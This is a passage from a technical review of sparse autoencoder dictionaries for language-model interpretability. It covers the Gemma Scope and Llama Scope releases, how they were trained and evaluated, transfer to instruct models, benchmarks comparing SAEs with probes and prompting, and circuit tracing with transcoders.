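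Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, but this doesn't prove that they find more concepts. If a model often represents "French" and "legal text" together, two separate latents add 2λ to the sparsity penalty each time both are active, while one latent for French legal text adds only λ. An SAE with spare latents may therefore learn this combination instead of a rarer concept it has missed. To help others study the problem, DeepMind trained SAEs with six widths from 16K to 524K on the same layer, using the same values of λ. The typical latent was active less often in the wider SAEs, as one would expect if latents become more specific. But every width still had a group of latents that were active on a very large share of tokens.

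The researchers also measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile. The SAEs did best on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because these are so formulaic. They did worst on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text. The SAEs may lack good latents for the way Gemma represents other languages.

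Reconstruction error also varied with position in the text. On the 9B model's middle layer, it was close to zero for the first token or two, then rose quickly. For attention outputs it levelled off after about 100 tokens, while for MLP outputs it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. The researchers attribute this to attention doing more when there is more earlier text to draw on, whereas MLPs do a lot of local work, such as recognising short phrases. Tests on very short prompts may therefore make an SAE look more accurate than it is on ordinary documents.

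Users with less memory can run both Gemma and the SAEs at 16 bits instead of 32 with almost no effect on delta loss. This is particularly useful for circuit analysis, where a researcher may need to insert many SAEs at once.

Lieberum and colleagues restated the results of two tests of how interpretable the latents are, both from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' work on JumpReLU. In one, human raters judged latents from three layers of the 9B model. In the other, a language model tried to predict the latents' activations from written explanations. Neither test showed much difference between JumpReLU, TopK and a third design called Gated, so using JumpReLU improves reconstruction but does not noticeably improve interpretability.

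### Training Llama Scope without storing activations

The Fudan researchers, from the OpenMOSS group, covered one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. They used the same three kinds of site as DeepMind and added a transcoder for each MLP. They trained each kind at two widths, 33K and 131K, which makes 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries, 64 of them transcoders. They trained on SlimPajama, a public dataset, so outsiders can train comparable SAEs on the same data.

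Zhengfu He and colleagues had no storage system like DeepMind's. By their count, a token takes 2 bytes as text but about 8,000 bytes as an activation, even at 16 bits per number, so they generated activations during training and discarded them after use. Llama fills a buffer with activations, and the SAE trains on them in random order. When half have been used, Llama refills the buffer and the program shuffles it again.

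If several GPUs are available, each holds a full copy of Llama and its own buffer, while the SAE is split across all of them. This works well because generating activations is slow but needs relatively little memory, whereas SAE training steps are fast but need a lot of memory for the SAE and its gradients. According to He and colleagues, a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model in this way.

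The drawback is that the researchers may have to run Llama on the same text twice to train SAEs of two widths at the same site. If a group wants only one or two SAEs, this repetition is a small burden compared with needing a disk system that few universities have. Storing the activations made more sense for DeepMind, which trained about ten SAEs at most sites.

### Changes to TopK

Llama Scope uses TopK with 50 active latents per token. He and colleagues changed the method in three ways.

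He and colleagues ranked latents by multiplying each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction, rather than by value alone. A latent with value 2 and a direction of length 2 therefore ranks above one with value 3 and a direction of length 1, because it adds a vector of length 4 to the reconstruction rather than 3. Others avoid the issue by resetting all directions to length 1 after every training step, which He and colleagues suspected made training less efficient. Their SAEs explained at least 5 percentage points more of the variance than a version with fixed lengths, but they did not trust this result and thought their fixed-length version might contain a bug.

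They also made the SAEs sparse gradually, lowering the number of active latents from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training. Without this schedule, many latents did not become active until about a third of the way through. The schedule did not change the final error, but the SAEs reached it sooner.

In the last change, made after training, He and colleagues replaced the rule of exactly 50 latents per token with a threshold, set so that 50 are active on average. The number can then vary from token to token, as with JumpReLU. Whether a latent is active also no longer depends on how strong the others are, which makes its activity easier to interpret. The switch had almost no effect on reconstruction. Each Llama Scope SAE has a single threshold for all its latents, whereas Gemma Scope has a separately trained threshold for every latent.

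### How good Llama Scope is

Llama Scope compared its SAEs with ones trained using ReLU and the L1 penalty. In the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, the new SAEs used about 50 latents per token, compared with up to 150 for the ReLU ones, and their reconstructions were at least as accurate. They explained roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the variance.

These percentages are not comparable with Gemma Scope's, because the two teams define the measure differently. DeepMind divides the squared error by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, while Llama Scope divides it by the squared length of the activation. If a one-dimensional activation is 9 half the time and 11 the other half, an SAE that always returns the average, 10, explains none of the variance by DeepMind's measure. It explains 99% by Llama Scope's, because the squared error is 1 and the squared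 activation is 81 or 121.

Delta loss doesn't have this problem, and in both suites, replacing the whole residual stream produces a larger delta loss than replacing one component's contribution to it. In Llama Scope, He et al. rate their residual-stream SAEs as generally the best, but their plots show delta losses from a few hundredths to more than 1 for the residual stream, and only about 0.01 or less for attention outputs.

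The researchers had GPT-4o rate the interpretability of 768 latents from 1 to 5, half from their own SAEs and half from the ReLU SAEs. The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. In a manual check of some of the latents, about 10% had no discernible pattern. GPT-4o saw only the 20 passages that activated each latent most, not the full range of activation strengths that Anthropic had used in 2023, so the scores may be too generous.

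The Fudan team also examined whether wider SAEs learn new features. They picked a latent for catastrophic historical events and found the latents with the most similar decoder directions in other SAEs for the same layer. The 131K SAE had one that was active only on text about Brexit, while the nearest latent in the smaller SAEs responded to historical movements in general. The team concludes that wider SAEs can learn new features and not just combinations of old ones. This is only one example, though, and it could equally be feature splitting.

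The *Llama Scope* paper says that dead latents were rarely an issue, but OpenMOSS's model card advises against using the wider SAEs for attention outputs because so many of their latents are inactive. The card says that the same thing happens in GPT-2 small and that the team was not certain why. The group's software page, *Language Model SAEs*, says that in August 2025 the group identified the main cause, which is that attention outputs mostly vary within a small part of the available space. The group's remedy is to initialize the latents' directions inside that part.

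#### Longer documents

People often give Llama much longer texts than the 1,024-token passages on which He and colleagues trained the SAEs. The team tested two of the layer-15 SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active latents had risen from 50 to 55. Reconstruction quality had mostly stopped declining by then. By these measures, the SAEs are usable on documents eight times as long as their training passages, but the measures don't show whether any latent represents information found only in long documents.

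### Using base-model dictionaries on instruct models

Nearly all the SAEs in both suites were trained on base models, while people talk to instruct models. If every fine-tuned version needed its own suite, public SAEs would be much less useful.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained one SAE on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then swapped them (*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, July 2024). The chat model's prediction error was 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with its own and 1.80 with the base model's. On the chat model, the base SAE used 126 latents per token, compared with 101 for the chat SAE. The chat SAE transferred less well to the base model, raising its error by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE.

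These figures leave out unusually long activations, less than 1% of the total, which the swapped SAEs reconstructed very badly. Most were at the token that marks the beginning of a text or at line breaks. Because other tokens attend to these positions, errors there spread to the rest of the text. Kissane and colleagues fixed the problem by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. It then performed about as well as the chat SAE, which had been trained on 800 million tokens. They did not check whether its latents were equally easy to interpret.

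Transfer failed completely for the first-generation Gemma 2B, probably because the weights of its base and instruct versions differ far more than usual. Researchers therefore have to test transfer on a new pair of models before relying on it.

Gemma 2 was an easier case. Lieberum and colleagues trained a few SAEs on the 9B instruct model and compared them with the base SAEs on 1,024 responses from the instruct model. The base SAEs raised prediction error only slightly more than the instruct SAEs did. Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res* model card gives this as the reason the suite has so few instruct SAEs. But the base SAEs were further behind on the other main measure, the share of variance left unexplained.

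To explain the difference, Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly the model uses existing features, while adding some new ones for chat that have little effect on the next token. An SAE that lacks the new features would then reconstruct activations less accurately but do little harm to predictions. If this is right, base SAEs are adequate for studying an instruct model's general knowledge but poorly suited to studying what fine-tuning added, such as how the model detects requests it should refuse.

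He et al. tested Llama Scope in a similar way, inserting the base model's SAEs for each layer's residual stream into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and running it on 4,000 real conversations. Only the final layer's SAEs did much worse than they had on the base model. At layer 15, the wider SAE raised prediction error by 0.090 on the instruct model, compared with 0.162 on the base model. The two tests used different text, so the smaller increase doesn't mean that the SAE suits the instruct model better. He et al. think that predictions on the chat text were harder to disturb. They trained no SAEs on the instruct model, so the test doesn't show how much better a dedicated one would have been.

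Both teams later paid more attention to fine-tuned models. OpenMOSS trained SAEs for a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason, and people can browse these SAEs on Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* page. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a successor for Gemma 3 in which every SAE for the base model has a counterpart fine-tuned for the instruct model.

### The two suites compared

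| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Sites in every layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; transcoders for 2B only | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream, transcoder |
| Dictionaries | 408 covering every layer; over 2,000 with all levels of sparsity | 256 |
| Widths | 16K to 1M | 33K and 131K |
| Active latents per token | Several choices for each SAE | About 50 |
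| Instruct models | SAEs for three layers of 9B | None in the original release |
| Training text | Not public | SlimPajama, public |
| Activations | Stored on disk at 32 bits | Generated during training at 16 bits |
| Licence for the SAEs | CC BY 4.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Interpretability | About equal to TopK and Gated SAEs | About equal to ReLU SAEs; roughly 10% of checked latents had no clear pattern |
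| Known weaknesses | Multilingual text | Wide SAEs for attention outputs; the last layer on the instruct model |

Both licences allow commercial use and modification, but the language models have their own licences. Gemma Scope is the better choice for studying how width or sparsity affects a result. Llama Scope is more convenient for researchers whose other experiments already use Llama, and it offers transcoders for a larger model. Researchers can also use the two suites together to check whether a finding about one model's latents holds for another company's model.

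Neither team showed that its SAEs outperform simpler methods at any practical task. Lieberum and colleagues listed this question among the open problems they hoped others would work on, and asked for fair comparisons with existing techniques.

### Cheaper ways to train dictionaries

Many outside researchers need SAEs for a model that neither suite covers. EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind Pythia, provides a training library that uses TopK and, like Llama Scope, generates activations during training. *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* includes a command that trains an SAE for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on one machine with eight GPUs, using at most 48 GB of memory on each. To stay within that limit, the program loads Llama at 8 bits per weight and distributes the SAEs across the GPUs. It uses no disk space for activations, but trying different settings takes longer because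 the program must rerun the model each time.

EleutherAI also released its own SAEs, including the set *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, which it trained on about 8.5 billion tokens, a similar amount to most of Gemma Scope. The training method lets users choose how many latents are active when they run an SAE, so one SAE can replace several. In another set, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, only the SAE for layer 24 had finished training when the model card was written, and the others were early checkpoints.

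Researchers can also train fewer SAEs. Each layer adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and one SAE might serve several of them. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers. They started with each layer in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose most dissimilar layers were closest. They used the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within each group, averaged over all groups, was below 0.2.

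The saving depends on the cost A of generating the activations, which stays the same, and the cost T of training one SAE. With L layers and G groups it is

1 − (A + GT)/(A + LT)

Suppose a model has 24 layers, the method sorts them into 12 groups, and generating the activations takes as much compute as training four SAEs. The total compute falls from the equivalent of training 28 SAEs to that of training 16, a saving of 43%. The saving approaches 50% as generating activations takes less compute relative to training. Grouping also halves the number of latents to label, which matters because, as Ghilardi and colleagues note, even automated labelling can cost thousands of dollars.

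They tested the method on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and cut training compute by up to half. A fair baseline uses the same reduced compute, for example to train a smaller SAE for every layer. On the largest model, the shared SAEs raised prediction error by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller SAEs. The shared SAEs' latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs. Grouping layers by similarity did not always help. On the smallest model, evenly spaced groups raised prediction error by 5.4%, compared with 6.0% for groups chosen by similarity. The last layer always needed its own SAE, and the experiments did not include a model close to the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

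A third approach is to start from an SAE for a smaller model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues learned a linear map with a constant offset between the residual streams of two models of different sizes. They used it to initialize the larger model's SAE from the smaller model's. In one case, this halved the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE.

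## What outside researchers found with the released dictionaries

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope saved outside researchers the work of training dictionaries, but their release didn't show whether SAEs can do anything simpler methods can't. Some researchers used the released dictionaries to look for mechanisms inside models and found a few good ones. From early 2025, others compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks with measurable results, and the SAEs usually did worse.

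### Latents for known and unknown entities

Language models often invent facts about people and things they know little about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope to test whether Gemma 2 represents the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. They asked the 2B and 9B models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and excluded the rest.

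They then ran the SAEs on the last token of each name. To score a latent as a detector of unknown entities, they subtracted the share of known entities that activated it from the share of unknown entities that did. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity and excluded any that were active on more than 2% of ordinary text. The top-ranked latents were in the middle layers. In the 2B model, the top "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the top "unknown" latent on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

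Steering showed that these latents affect what the model does. The researchers asked the 2B instruct model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it normally declined to answer. Adding the direction of the "unknown" latent raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity, and also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" latent reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model then invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. Removing the "unknown" direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations. Because vectors that large could disturb a model in many ways, the researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same strength for comparison.

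The "unknown" latent seems to work by interfering with recall. Some attention heads in later layers move facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name reduced this attention even when the name was known.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the refusals came from the instruct model, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning made use of an existing mechanism. They found the same pattern, with weaker effects, in Gemma 2 9B and, using Llama Scope, in Llama 3.1 8B. They also looked for latents that predict wrong answers. The best one, from an older SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it would score a random wrong answer above a random correct one 73% of the time. Chance is 50%.

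This is one of the clearest discoveries made with a public suite, but it may not have required an SAE. The researchers had lists of known and unknown entities, so they could have subtracted one list's average activation from the other's and steered with the difference. Later studies made this kind of comparison standard.

### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers have no labels for what they want to find. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied such a case with SAEs that they trained for Pythia-70M and released. Their method treats each latent, and each SAE's reconstruction error, as a component of the model. It uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the model's answer and keeps the components whose estimated effect is above a threshold.

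The researchers first tested the method on verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, while a neuron circuit needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favours the SAEs because their circuit includes the reconstruction errors, which contain everything the latents miss. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely reduced performance.

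They then trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The circuit behind its answers contained 67 latents. The researchers read the passages that activated each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They called this method SHIFT. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. For gender, 50% is ideal, because the classifier's output then carries no information about gender.

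| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck, an existing method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Without 55 neurons, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Without the 55 latents | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Without the 55 latents, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

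With retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues didn't use such data to choose the latents. The neurons did worse, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose them. However, the people judging the latents had put the gender cue in the data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone who had never thought of gender would have noticed it.

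### Comparing versions of a model

Researchers can also use a fixed dictionary to compare a model before and after a change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task: logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. The activations hardly changed direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.960 to the originals. But when Chopra passed both sets of activations through the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the latents differed much more. For the inference task, their similarity at layer 22 fell to 0.557.

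Some of this gap may come from using cosine similarity. If all activations share a large constant part, their similarity stays high whatever else changes. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting the shared (10, 0) leaves two opposite vectors. An SAE's constants can remove such a shared part, and its thresholds turn small changes into latents that switch on or off. The result therefore shows that raw similarity is a poor guide to what fine-tuning changed, but 0.557 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the latents would change after a random change of the same size to the activations.

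Chopra also concludes that safety training changes early layers more than other training does. At layer 7, three directions of change switched unusually many latents on or off after safety training, compared with one for each of the other tasks. But by latent similarity, safety training changed that layer slightly less (a similarity of 0.898) than the inference (0.874) and mathematics (0.894) tasks did.

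In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied official Gemma Scope SAEs to pruned models, in which some weights have been set to zero to save memory. On Gemma 3 1B, removing half the weights with a method called Wanda raised the share of activation variance that the SAE failed to explain only from 0.011 to 0.024. They conclude that existing SAEs remain usable after moderate pruning. But the same pruning raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020. The SAE was accurately reconstructing the activations of a model that no longer worked, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents are still useful.

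### SAEBench and the limits of reconstruction

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to measure more directly what people want from an SAE. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and also tested SAEs from Gemma Scope. Their eight metrics include reconstruction, automated interpretability scores, and tests of whether a few latents can be used to detect a concept or change one fact without changing others. In one test, the researchers try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people in Paris speak French.

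SAEs that reconstructed activations best often did worse on other metrics. The Matryoshka design reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. It trains nested dictionaries, in which a small set of latents must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger set that includes the first must do the same, and so on.

Matryoshka's main advantage is that it reduces feature absorption. If an SAE has one latent for mammals and another for pigs, text about pigs should activate both. But the SAE activates one fewer latent if the "pig" latent also represents "mammal". The "mammal" latent then covers every mammal except pigs, and a researcher who relies on its label will miss them. Among the designs tested, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka, so researchers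 can't assume that a wider SAE is a better detector.

Training methods have improved in response. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a version of the Matryoshka loss and a penalty that keeps latents from activating on a large share of tokens. Critics of SAEs could therefore be describing faults in the 2024 suites that later suites have partly fixed.

Chanin found that scores on two of the benchmark's metrics could get worse with training: Spurious Correlation Removal, which is based on SHIFT, and Targeted Probe Perturbation, which tests whether removing one class's latents leaves other classes unaffected. Some results were also very noisy. Chanin ran one version of the second test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, for an average score of 0.094. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, nearly as much as that average, before a single run of each could reliably show which was better.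 Matryoshka's good results on these two metrics are therefore weak evidence in its favor, but it also did best on absorption and on detecting concepts.

### AxBench

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared them with other methods for detecting concepts and steering models. They used two layers from each of the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents.

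For detection, GPT-4o-mini wrote passages about each concept, and the hardest negative examples used a related word in a different sense. The steering test measured whether each method could make Gemma include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and the other half to score it.

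| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Yes | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the same study | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE latent with the matching label | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
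| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Ferrando and colleagues could have tried difference in means, which is a simple subtraction. This method beat the SAEs on both tasks with at most 144 labelled examples per concept. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best.

The last two rows help explain the poor detection score. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries therefore often contained a latent that could detect the concept, but choosing by automatic label picked a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss abstract concepts. But even the better latents did only about as well as word counts, which don't use Gemma's activations. Choosing latents with labelled examples didn't improve steering.

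#### Replies on steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that a latent that detects a concept may be the wrong one for producing it. They distinguished input latents, which activate on particular text, from output latents, which make the model produce particular text. One input latent was active on the word "primary", but steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". Their score for identifying output latents needs only one run of the model and no labelled examples. Steering improved two- to threefold when they left out latents with low scores.

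*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the usual method of selecting the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best one for steering. This is partly because, with feature splitting, some lower-ranked latents for a concept may steer about as well as the top-ranked ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, focused on the latents' labels. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to the latents that were active mainly on posts with that tag and kept the 50 best pairs that passed their filters. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored better. Random latents with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues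 had reported.

This result supports the view that bad labels were a large part of the problem, but the comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches from SAEs with 131,000 latents each, and they took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

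Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that prompting is an unfair baseline, since developers train instruct models to follow prompts. This objection doesn't matter to someone who just wants an answer about baseball, but it matters more to researchers who steer a latent to check its label, because they can't learn what a latent does by prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for production use.

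### Probing and DeepMind's change of priorities

SAEs should be better suited to detecting concepts with probes than to steering. A probe trained on a model's raw activations has thousands of inputs and may fit accidental patterns, especially with few examples. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe limited to a few latents should avoid this problem.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets, mostly using Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope. They made the task difficult in four ways: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but with so many datasets this could happen by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results when they chose the best method for each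 dataset using validation data. They found no consistent improvement.

The paper also examined the argument that SAEs are better for discovery than detection. SAEs at first looked useful for finding misleading cues and badly labelled data, but the researchers got similar results without them, for example by looking at the text on which an ordinary probe gave its highest scores.

In March 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope published its own negative results. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, while probes based on a few SAE latents did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompts. SAEs trained on chat data closed about half the gap. The original SAEs came mostly from base models, so their training data probably caused some of the failure,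 but linear probes still did better than the SAEs trained on chat data.

The team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, citing these results and similar work by others. It suspected that the field was investing too much in SAEs, though it did not call them useless. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, it repeated that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", but hoped that the new suite would be useful to others. Gemma Scope 2 is larger than the original and covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

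SAEs may still be useful for discovering concepts that researchers haven't thought of. Difference in means and linear probes require a researcher to name a concept and collect examples of it, while an SAE provides a list of candidates without either step. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction and suggest that the two approaches can complement each other. SHIFT is the best example of discovery, because researchers could see from the latents what the classifier was using. DeepMind's test and AxBench didn't test discovery, because both gave the simpler methods examples of the right concept.

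### Different seeds and random models

The latents an SAE learns depend partly on chance, which matters if SAEs are mainly useful for discovery. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents appeared with both seeds. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way to break down activations, rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Someone who finds no latent for a concept in a released SAE might have found one if the developer had used another seed.

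Borobia and colleagues report even less agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds. Only 1.1 to 3.9% of latents had a close match in the other SAE, meaning that each latent was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. The problem is probably smaller for public suites, because the researchers trained their SAEs on 1.5 million tokens, while DeepMind used at least 4 billion for each Gemma Scope SAE.

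When SAEs were trained on an original model and a lightly pruned one, 50 to 80% of their latents matched. The researchers take this as evidence that pruning preserves features. But both SAEs started from the same seed, so many latents may have matched because they began in the same random direction and moved little in training. That could also explain the researchers' most surprising result, that rarely active latents survive pruning best, because training changes them less.

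Interpretability scores can't show which latents reflect something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights, including Pythia's first checkpoint, from before any training. For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents, then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent.

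Scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the gap was larger for small models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector, and scores fell almost to chance. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn the kind of easily explained single-token latents that Anthropic found in its shuffled model.

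However, latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract concepts, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend comparing every result with a random model and measuring how abstract the latents are. Like Korznikov and colleagues' results with partly random SAEs, these findings show that a high interpretability score is not enough evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned.

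### The benefits and risks of shared dictionaries

Most of these tests would have been impossible with the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. Nobody outside Anthropic could extend Templeton and colleagues' comparison of steering methods beyond its seven concepts. Wu and colleagues could test hundreds of concepts because the Gemma weights, the SAEs and the labels were all public. Jørgensen and Hansen could then challenge the result on the same model, and their whole experiment took less than a day on one data-centre GPU for most forums. DeepMind also made its own work easier to criticise by releasing the SAEs before anyone had shown they were useful.

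The same convenience means that many studies depend on the same materials.

| Study | Models | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma Scope |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | Mostly Gemma 2 9B | Mostly Gemma Scope |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M | Their own, Gemma Scope |
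| Jørgensen and Hansen | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Scope |
| Chopra | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope 2 |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Their own |
| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | Their own |

Six of the eight studies use a Gemma Scope suite, and several also rely on Neuronpedia's labels. Researchers often choose SAEs based on what is available on Neuronpedia. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, used whichever sparsity level was available there for each layer. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, Wu and colleagues used relatively dense SAEs because those already had labels. That choice probably didn't matter much, since sparser SAEs steered about equally well in Jørgensen and Hansen's tests.

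When an SAE from Gemma Scope fails a test, the cause could be Google's training settings, the automatic labels, something unusual about Gemma, or SAEs in general. Another study of the same suite can rule out bad labels, as Jørgensen and Hansen tried to do, but separating the other causes requires different models and dictionaries. When Karvonen and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on different models, the design's advantage at removing misleading cues from a classifier appeared on Gemma 2 2B but not on Pythia-160M. They suspect that the smaller model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

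## Circuit tracing on closed and open models, 2025

Most studies of the released dictionaries examined latents one at a time. A latent for Texas is evidence that a model represents Texas, but it doesn't show which earlier latents activated it or how it affects the answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that traced chains of latents through Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model. An open-source version of the method for small Gemma and Llama models followed in May. In December Google DeepMind released dictionaries suited to the method for the whole Gemma 3 family.

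### Transcoders

SAEs are awkward for tracing because the MLPs between a latent in one layer and a latent in a later one contain thousands of nonlinear neurons. Researchers can use gradients to estimate how much the first latent affects the second, as Marks and colleagues did, but the estimate holds only for the text they ran the model on. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent. A test on one sentence doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the later latent too.

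Their solution is to replace the MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output using a few active latents z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Apart from the target, these are the formulas of a ReLU SAE.

The connection between two latents is now simple. Latent i in an early layer adds its decoder direction d_i, multiplied by its value z_i, to the residual stream. Latent j in a later layer measures the stream along its encoder direction e_j. At the same token, the direct contribution of i to j is therefore

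z_i (d_i · e_j)

If latent i's activation, z_i, is 5 and the dot product is 0.6, latent i adds 3 to latent j's value before the ReLU. z_i depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can look for what might activate a latent without running the model. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which are endings of Polish surnames.

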